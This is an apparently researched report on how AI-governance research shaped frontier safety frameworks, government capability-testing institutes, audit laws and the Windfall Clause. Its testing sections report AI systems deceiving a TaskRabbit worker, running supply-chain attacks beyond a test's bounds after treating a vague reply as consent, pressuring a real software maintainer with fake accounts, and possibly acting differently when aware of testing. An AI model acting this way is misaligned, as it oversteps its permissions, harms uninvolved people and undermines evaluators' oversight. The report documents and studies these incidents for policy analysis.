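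Neither METR nor Anthropic has published drafts, so outsiders cannot tell who wrote which part of Anthropic's policy. The two groups were also close. METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, for help with framing and language. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, later joined the company and led the policy's 2026 rewrite. These ties help explain why the proposal became company policy so quickly. An equally good paper by a researcher without such ties would probably not have the same result.

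Without METR, Anthropic would probably still have published some kind of safety policy, because it had promised at the White House in July 2023 to test its models for dangerous abilities. METR's researchers probably contributed the conditional form, in which a company states in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the drafters of the EU code all used that form later.

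### Government deadlines

Governments took up the idea almost as early as companies did. METR's proposal cites discussions of responsible scaling in a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, and a press release from a California state senator. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and issued a guide to good practice that began with "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic already had a policy with thresholds, while OpenAI described one it was still writing.

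Later adopters kept to the governments' timetable. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul commitments, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite of its framework, it gave more credit to its own example, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. For the slower companies, a public deadline seems a better explanation than a rival's example. But the governments were asking for something that researchers had designed, so the design and the deadline may both have been necessary.

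In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes another mechanism, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He reports that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible in an industry that competes hard for staff, but he gives no figures, and the claim helps justify Anthropic's strategy of building technology it considers dangerous.

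### Did companies want to forestall regulation?

Companies may instead have adopted frameworks to persuade governments that they could police themselves. Within weeks, some of METR's readers raised a related worry, that its proposal would seem to offer responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a good substitute for regulation, and METR edited the proposal on 26 October 2023. That same month *RSPs are pauses done right*, an online essay, presented the policies as a more concrete proposal than anything from campaigners for a pause in AI development. If legislators drew the same comparison, METR's proposal may have weakened support for stricter measures, which would be a harm caused by the research.

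A company that mainly wanted to avoid laws would resist having its framework made into one, and the record on this is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic supported SB 53 a year later, but it had little to lose, since the law mostly required it to continue what it was doing and put the same duty on its rivals.

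A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set a floor and leave states free to go further in most areas.

Companies may have adopted safety frameworks only to look responsible. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because no company has published internal documents on its motives. The explanation fits the reluctant signatories better than it fits Anthropic, which adopted its policy before anyone required one. Even if it is right, researchers could have influenced the frameworks, because a company that only wants to look responsible still needs a model to copy.

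### The end of the pause pledge

Anthropic's original policy "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 removed the pledge in February 2026. In April the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which leaves the decision entirely to Anthropic.

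Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Second, political opinion had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND had judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. An executive was blunter about the commercial side, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats.

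According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy created a bad incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

METR had anticipated part of this problem in 2023. Its proposal allowed a developer to continue if reckless rivals made stopping more dangerous, but only after the developer had tried all other remedies, including pushing hard for regulation. The developer also had to tell its employees, board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened it to cover rivals that were about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was always conditional, though many readers had taken it as binding.

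Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 safeguards, but stronger protection of model weights against hostile states is now only a recommendation. The company also promises a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it will grade itself.

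Anthropic's old policy required it to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own once the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of progress, and dropped the obligation. The timing is awkward, but it does not prove that Anthropic was avoiding the obligation, since the company had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model on 10 February.

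Critics concluded that companies' promises meant little if the company that made the best-known one could withdraw it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund worried most that the company would now release models with unacceptable risks and that others would use the change as an excuse. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation. They still came to see the revision more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred an honest policy to a pledge it would not keep.

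### Changes at other companies

OpenAI made its safeguards depend more openly on its rivals before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it revised its framework to reserve the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it said it would acknowledge the change publicly. The same revision stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework that September, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and more material on models that might resist control or shutdown.

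By 2025, these companies agreed much more on publishing a framework than on what to put in it. One part of Anthropic's 2026 revision may also be spreading: Risk Reports, which give structured explanations of the company's decisions to proceed. In March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that gave such explanations. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* mentioned useful risk reports from OpenAI and sometimes Google.

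### Documents and conduct

Publishing a framework is easy, so the number of frameworks is weak evidence that companies have changed their behavior. The best evidence of change comes from Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with its policy, and that some other companies have since built similar ones to guard against biological weapons. But in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

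Anthropic has also reported lapses. In 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late and omitting from some tests basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which could make a model look safer than it was. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to a blogger's reading in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A safeguard can therefore be in the policy for most of a year without working fully, and outsiders learned of this gap only because the company told them.

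Assessments comparing several companies have been unflattering. In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave no company more than a D for its plans to keep control of human-level AI. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so its grades reflect a demanding standard. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on the model, and that August sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

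The most detailed independent checks are METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR knows these policies well, but it also helped invent them and may want them to succeed. Even so, its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low.

Anthropic's next report, in August, stated that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of the report implied that progress had sped up by a factor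 of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

Other readers cannot settle the disagreement. METR spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others speed up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

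On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement at the time. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to put stronger safeguards in place or pause. Under the current policy, it plans to record all critical development work, use AI to search those records for security threats, pursue ambitious security research and report on its progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company met a related goal nearly three months ahead of schedule by completing an automated system for finding ways round its biological-weapons classifiers.

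These plans are not necessarily legally binding. To comply with SB 53 and similar laws, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Mowshowitz lists objections from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who says this framework is weaker than the main policy and contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, California could punish Anthropic for violating the weaker document, while the stronger one would remain a voluntary promise.

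## Dangerous-capability tests and the setting of a research agenda

A frontier safety framework works only if somebody can measure the abilities that trigger its safeguards. Developers do this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build a weapon. Very few of these evaluations existed when METR proposed the frameworks in 2023. By the end of that year the British and American governments had each created an institute to run such tests, and people who had written papers calling for them soon worked at both.

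Research can set an agenda even if nobody adopts its proposals, so its influence is more likely to appear in new teams, budgets and follow-up studies than in clauses copied from it. These signs are easy to find but hard to interpret, because when a subject grows quickly, early papers on it look ahead of their time whether or not anyone read them. The best evidence of influence is therefore a feature of the new work that came from the research and that a government reacting to the same events would probably not have chosen on its own.

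### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how they affect people. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark had recently co-founded Anthropic. They thought facial recognition and deepfakes (realistic faked videos) had caught governments off guard, although both technologies had been in development for over a decade. Governments already tracked inflation and road traffic, but they convened experts on AI as problems came up, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow.

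Whittlestone and Clark took as one of their models Gender Shades, a 2018 audit which found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less consistently for some genders and skin types. IBM updated its system in response, and in 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems for similar faults. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously. They also suggested counting research papers by field, tracking the computing power behind new results and holding competitions to measure progress in robotics. Governments would do much of this themselves, partly to develop a group of officials who understood the technology.

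In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information, so officials would test only what an ordinary customer could buy. The British and American institutes test models before customers can buy them, so that practice must have come from somewhere other than this proposal.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments ignored them, companies would exploit the lack of measurement, unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried and uninformed laws, and industry would pay for measurement schemes that suited its own commercial interests.

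### The tests of GPT-4 and the paper of May 2023

Outsiders first tested unreleased models for dangerous abilities through private arrangements with companies. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in early 2023, ARC Evals, the team now called METR, tested whether the models could escape human control, earn money and run copies of themselves. During the GPT-4 tests, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and other outside testers examined GPT-4's hacking skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals.

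That May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an unusually explicit theory of impact for such tests, with a diagram. Evaluators find out what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The developer uses the results to assess risk, and the assessment informs decisions about whether to continue training or release the model, how to secure it and what to tell outsiders. The paper uses "extreme" for risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

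"Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" (2023) listed nine dangerous abilities: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of being tested, and self-proliferation. It offered a rule of thumb for treating a model as highly dangerous, which was that its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if somebody misused it or it pursued harmful aims itself. Only strong evidence about the model's behaviour could then justify release. The paper predicted that this evidence would be the hardest to get, because a model might behave well in tests and badly when it had a real opportunity to cause harm.

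Policymakers were asked to track dangerous capabilities, fund outside testing, require external audits of the most capable models and build the tests into regulation.

### The taskforce, the summit and the institute

The British government announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023, according to Computer Weekly. This was a month before Shevlane and colleagues published, so their paper fails a hoop test as a cause of the taskforce's creation, but it passes one as a cause of the taskforce's mission. The April announcement had put much of its emphasis on building British capability in AI models. In September the government renamed the body, and in its first progress report the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its job as building "an AI research team that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI".

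Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, found one frontier AI researcher in the responsible department when he arrived in June. He measured progress by his team's combined years of frontier AI experience, which had risen from 3 to 150 by late October (Hogarth, 2023, *Second progress report*). Some of that experience came from people who had co-written the paper. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Paul Christiano, co-founder of ARC Evals' parent organisation, joined the advisory board. Divya Siddarth came on secondment, and the Taskforce hired Jade Leung from OpenAI. ARC Evals and a RAND team that included Jeff Alstott became partners.

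On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The taskforce prepared ten-minute demonstrations of AI risks for the guests. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended using test results in this way. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and agreed to an international review of the scientific evidence. The government asked Bengio to chair the review.

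The taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), Donelan (2023) told the House of Lords in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*. The institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2023), listed four subjects for early tests: abilities that could help criminals and terrorists, effects on society, the strength of companies' safeguards, and loss of control. The institute would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. Of the four measures proposed in the paper, Britain had adopted tracking and funding but not compulsory audits or regulation.

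### How well the record supports each link

| Link | Evidence for it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal to 2023 paper | Both 2021 authors co-wrote the paper, which cites the proposal | The paper relies on access that the proposal ruled out |
| GPT-4 tests to 2023 paper | The paper describes the tests, and Christiano co-wrote it | Other authors had test projects of their own |
| 2023 paper to taskforce | Four authors advised or joined the taskforce | The taskforce came first, and its progress reports cite neither paper |
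| GPT-4 testers to UK institute | The testers were official partners, and their terms recur in the founding document | The testers' terms were already spreading among AI companies |
| Taskforce to UK institute | The minister described one as becoming the other | Nothing |

The overlap in people is only weak evidence that the paper shaped the taskforce. Few people in 2023 knew how to test advanced models, so the taskforce would probably have recruited some of the paper's authors even if nobody there had heard of the paper. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the overlap had a 90 per cent chance of occurring when the paper shaped the taskforce and a 70 per cent chance when it did not, finding it would raise a 50 per cent belief in the paper's influence only to 56 per cent.

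Shared wording is stronger evidence. ARC Evals called what it tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation". The institute's founding document lists the abilities to deceive operators, "autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene" as signs that people might lose control of a system. A civil servant worried about runaway AI would be unlikely to pair replication with adaptation unprompted, so the match is good evidence that the team that tested GPT-4 shaped the institute's programme, directly or through people who had read its work. Other similar phrases are too common to be evidence of influence. Whittlestone and Clark feared that industry would "mark their own work", and the taskforce did not want companies "marking their own homework", but this is a stock British complaint about self-regulation.

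Other researchers also took up the subject. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*, a 2024 paper on testing, cites the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues. But it came from Google DeepMind, where ten of the 2023 paper's authors worked, so it does not show that the idea had spread far.

### Alarm, the prime minister and the companies

Public alarm explains the institute's timing better than the papers do. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened the institute's founding document by calling the release a "Sputnik moment for humanity". Without that release, the 2021 proposal might have gone unused. But alarm does not explain why Britain chose to build a laboratory instead of hiring more regulators or requiring labels on AI products.

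The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, is another possible influence on the institute. The taskforce wrote that he had given it its mission, and he announced the institute himself a week before the summit. He wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and as host he needed something to present at the summit. His role, rather than the papers, could explain why the institute was funded and set up quickly. It is less likely to explain what the institute would test, because a prime minister would normally leave that to specialists.

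The companies had access to the government and a motive. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the same week that Shevlane and colleagues published, and in June he announced that the three companies would open their models to the taskforce. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for those companies. A developer that expects oversight might well prefer an institute that can test models but not block them. The UK government's guide for the summit, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), partly supports this explanation, since it lists model evaluation among the practices that leading companies had already promised in July.

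However, the paper called for compulsory audits and binding rules, which companies seeking the lightest oversight had little reason to propose. The British government may have dropped these proposals because of lobbying or because it was reluctant to regulate a young industry, and outsiders cannot tell which without the minutes of its meetings. The most defensible claim is that ChatGPT and Sunak led Britain to act in 2023, and that a small group of researchers, many of them at companies, largely determined that it would focus on testing.

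### The American institute and the new names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in 2023 and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic the following year. Christiano became the institute's head of AI safety. The British and American institutes agreed to cooperate and began testing models jointly.

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. On 14 February the British one became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's main work stayed much the same,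 testing for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, and all five leading American developers had agreed to give it early access.

The tests' survival is better evidence of the research agenda's influence than their launch. An administration that disliked the word "safety" and had repealed Biden's executive order kept them going. It may have done so because researchers had by then made testing the normal way to deal with an unfamiliar model. It may equally have done so because any government worries about weapons and hacking, in which case officials would eventually have started similar tests without the papers.

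The American centre's position then worsened. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order, which President Trump had signed despite his earlier retreat. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes a contest between the centre and security officials who wanted more say over the tests. OpenAI argued for keeping the centre's power. The order led to a voluntary testing framework, which the White House finished in August but had not published by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that the centre still had no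 permanent leader and that its staff were reporting to the White House.

### Whether the tests change decisions

The clearest effects are on safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Anthropic gave a similar account that month of weaknesses the two government institutes had found in Claude's safeguards. Both companies gain from looking cooperative, but the flaws were specific, the repairs addressed them directly, and the companies' own testers had evidently missed them. Without government testing, an attacker might have found them first. Research directly changed only small decisions, as Carol Weiss would have predicted.

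The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models in 2026 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This comparison comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The article puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that of the American institute, which has about $15 million this year. A listing shows that the company received the finding, but not always that it fixed the vulnerability.

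Evidence that government tests have changed a release is much thinner. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic took the models offline. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested one of the models only days before. Transformer's reporting points to a struggle among senior officials, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and business leaders, in which the test results had little influence, although the timing is consistent with the test having caused the decision. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

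Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that a country that did not measure AI would be surprised and improvise. In 2026 the United States had a testing body and improvised anyway, so their theory of impact lacked a step. Someone with authority must also be required to consult the results, or at least be in the habit of doing so.

The British institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were revealing but inconclusive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises that the institute gave the model before its public release, with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on) against targets outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not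 to* (2026) reports rates of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra often requested permission first. It received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, which it sometimes treated as consent.

OpenAI released Astra weeks before the institute published these figures, with filters it had designed to block such behaviour. The public record therefore does not show whether OpenAI strengthened the filters because of the test or would have shipped them anyway. The institute also warned that the model might have noticed that it was in a simulation and acted differently, a problem that Shevlane and colleagues had foreseen.

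They had also foreseen that tests could do harm. In July 2026 the institute gave AI agents internet access during a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. Some acted against real people uninvolved in the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, according to a later investigation (AISI 2026). The attempt did no real damage. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents in their own tests that summer. These accidents have to be weighed against the benefits of the testing agenda.

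### What the agenda left out

Critics say the focus on catastrophe has crowded out other questions. Deborah Raji shared this worry about the Horizon fellows in Congress, and the British case gives it some support. Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 list began with the harms of systems already in use, including bias. Two years later, Shevlane and colleagues excluded from their scope risks that depend mostly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, as well as risks from models that do important jobs badly.

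The institute began with societal effects as one of its four subjects, and in October 2023 the taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, as a research director. By early 2024 the institute and Chowdhury had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue her other projects. A year later the government dropped bias from the institute's focus.

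Shevlane and colleagues made their choice because they thought existing tests of accuracy and reliability would be adequate for incompetent models, and that testing a model reveals little about harms that depend on the society around it. A defender can add that ministers, not researchers, removed bias from the remit, and that the institute's money was new. None of these facts shows crowding out in the strict sense, which would mean that research on bias or jobs shrank, or grew more slowly than it would have otherwise. But talented people and ministers' attention are limited even when budgets grow. An evaluator could compare Britain with a country that had no institute, looking at where AI researchers moved after 2023 and which subjects government grants favoured.

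Others object that the tests do not cover dangerous capabilities well enough. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, warns that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. It still asks governments to track AI capabilities, five years after Whittlestone and Clark did, and proposes compulsory reporting by developers. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* adds that the institute's findings are not binding and that OpenAI and Anthropic have complained about countries using different methods. Comparing results across countries became harder still in 2026, when CAISI stopped publishing its own.

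## Outside audits and the Windfall Clause

Testing a model shows what it can do, but not whether the company that built it guards it properly, reports accidents or follows its own safety framework. Checking those things requires inspecting the company itself. Researchers had proposed ways to do such inspections by early 2020, and in 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require them. An overlapping group of researchers proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by AI companies to give the public a share of any enormous future profits. No leading developer has announced such a promise.

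Outside audits and the Windfall Clause are useful to compare because they had such similar beginnings. The three papers behind them appeared between December 2019 and April 2020, and four of the six people who proposed the Windfall Clause, including Dafoe and Flynn, also contributed to the main report on auditing. Differences in the researchers' ability, contacts or reputation are therefore unlikely to explain why only one idea advanced.

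### Auditors and licensed regulators

More than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles by 2020, but outsiders could not check whether they kept to them, because much of the evidence was in trade secrets, personal data and systems that criminals might misuse. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) suggested third-party auditing as a way round this. A company gives an independent auditor confidential access, and the auditor checks what the company did against the company's claims or an outside standard. The auditor can then publish a verdict without revealing the confidential information.

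Brundage and colleagues were less sure who should do this work. They considered a body with government-backed powers to punish, a group of government agencies, private experts, and internal audits with published results. They doubted that licensing auditors was feasible, given the variety of AI methods, and left open who would pay. They recommended only that a task force study how to conduct and fund audits.

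One possible answer was already in print. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argued that public agencies had too little money and technical skill to keep up with AI. Jack Clark was then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield was a professor at the University of Toronto. They wanted private organisations to compete to do the regulating:

1. A government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
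2. Private organisations devise ways to achieve it, which might include rules, inspections or monitoring software. The government licenses those whose methods pass its tests.
3. Every company in the industry must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can impose requirements and fines.
4. Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency.
5. The government keeps measuring results, and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator that falls short.

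Without government oversight, private regulators could win customers by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield took this danger seriously because of the credit rating agencies, which grade the risk of bonds. Bond sellers have paid for these grades since the 1970s, and American officials gave approved agencies a protected role with almost no oversight. The agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Boeing was a second warning. Its own staff certified much of its work on behalf of the aviation regulator, and two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

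Clark and Hadfield found a more hopeful precedent in medical devices. Under a scheme that became fully operational in 2017, five countries accept a single private audit of a manufacturer, and officials audit the auditors. The number of participating manufacturers grew from 222 to 2,711 in about 20 months, though Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge whether the scheme worked.

They warned that an industry of two or three companies could not support several competing regulators. This weakness in their proposal matters especially for frontier models, which only a handful of companies train.

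### A promise to share extreme profits

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a binding promise that a company would make before it had any serious prospect of extreme profits. If its annual profits later passed a set share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, it would owe a donation. The rate would rise in steps, like income tax:

| Profits as a share of world product | Share owed of the profits in that band |
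|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Distributors would spend the money to benefit humanity in general, and particularly to address harm done by AI, for example by retraining people who had lost their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues left the choice of distributors to later research.

In an example from "The Windfall Clause", a company makes a profit of $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. On the next $2.412 trillion, up to 1 per cent of world product, it owes 1 per cent, or $24.12 billion. On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20 per cent, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

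The cost looked much smaller in 2019, when such profits were remote. O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a company had a 1 per cent chance of reaching this position by 2060 and would then owe $488.12 billion every year for ever. Discounting future payments at 10 per cent a year, they put the present cost at $649 million. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, had given the equivalent of $414 million. But their assumptions give a present cost of about $1 billion. The payments would be worth about $4.9 trillion in 2060, four decades of discounting reduce that to roughly $100 billion, and the 1 per cent chance reduces it to about $1 billion. A very large company could afford either figure, but the higher one weakens their comparison with ordinary corporate giving.

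The low expected cost also supported O'Keefe and colleagues' legal argument. American courts judge directors' decisions by what the directors could have known at the time, and usually defer to them. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the Windfall Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later brought him more than $5.3 billion.

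O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that government taxation of such profits might be better than a private promise, and suggested reducing what a company owed if its combined burden grew too large. But they argued that a private promise could send money across borders, and that it required persuading individual companies rather than political majorities. They also worried that companies would escape through loopholes or creative accounting, and admitted that the Clause alone probably could not stop a company that intended to break its word.

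### What the audit laws require

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but SB 315 was the first to require those developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audit requirement applies to developers of large models with annual revenue above $500 million.

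The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), which analyzes a California bill and also describes the Illinois one, lists what the audit report must cover: the company's compliance with the law, any material departures and the reasons for them, the company's internal controls, and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the company must publish a summary.

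An audit of this kind checks only whether a company has met its legal duties, so a company with a modest framework could earn a good report, as under SB 53. Nobody has seen yet how strict the auditors will be, because legislators moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, the radio station Rewind 93.5 reported. The state can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules instead, including federal audit rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

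California took a weaker approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill.

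As first drafted, SB 813 would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified their model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By June 2026, the bill no longer included this immunity, and it would create a seven-member commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI.

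The signed law has neither the immunity nor the commission. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for removing them. The law explicitly does not require developers to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm done by an AI system, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

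A verifier may also take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This condition prevents the most direct conflict of interest, but a verifier known for harsh verdicts could still lose customers, especially since companies do not have to hire one.

### Promises in Washington

The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that appointed a friendly auditor, or none, would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

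Earlier that month Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company instead of relying on the documents it sends them. He committed Anthropic to the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Readers must still take the evaluators' word for what they find, as the redactions in METR's review of Anthropic showed.

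The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, is closer to the 2020 proposal. According to Fathom, it would set one public standard, license competing verifiers to apply it, and let the government revoke their licences. An earlier discussion draft from the same two members would have made the largest developers hire a licensed verifier. These features match steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 of Clark and Hadfield's scheme.

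### Which links to the papers are documented

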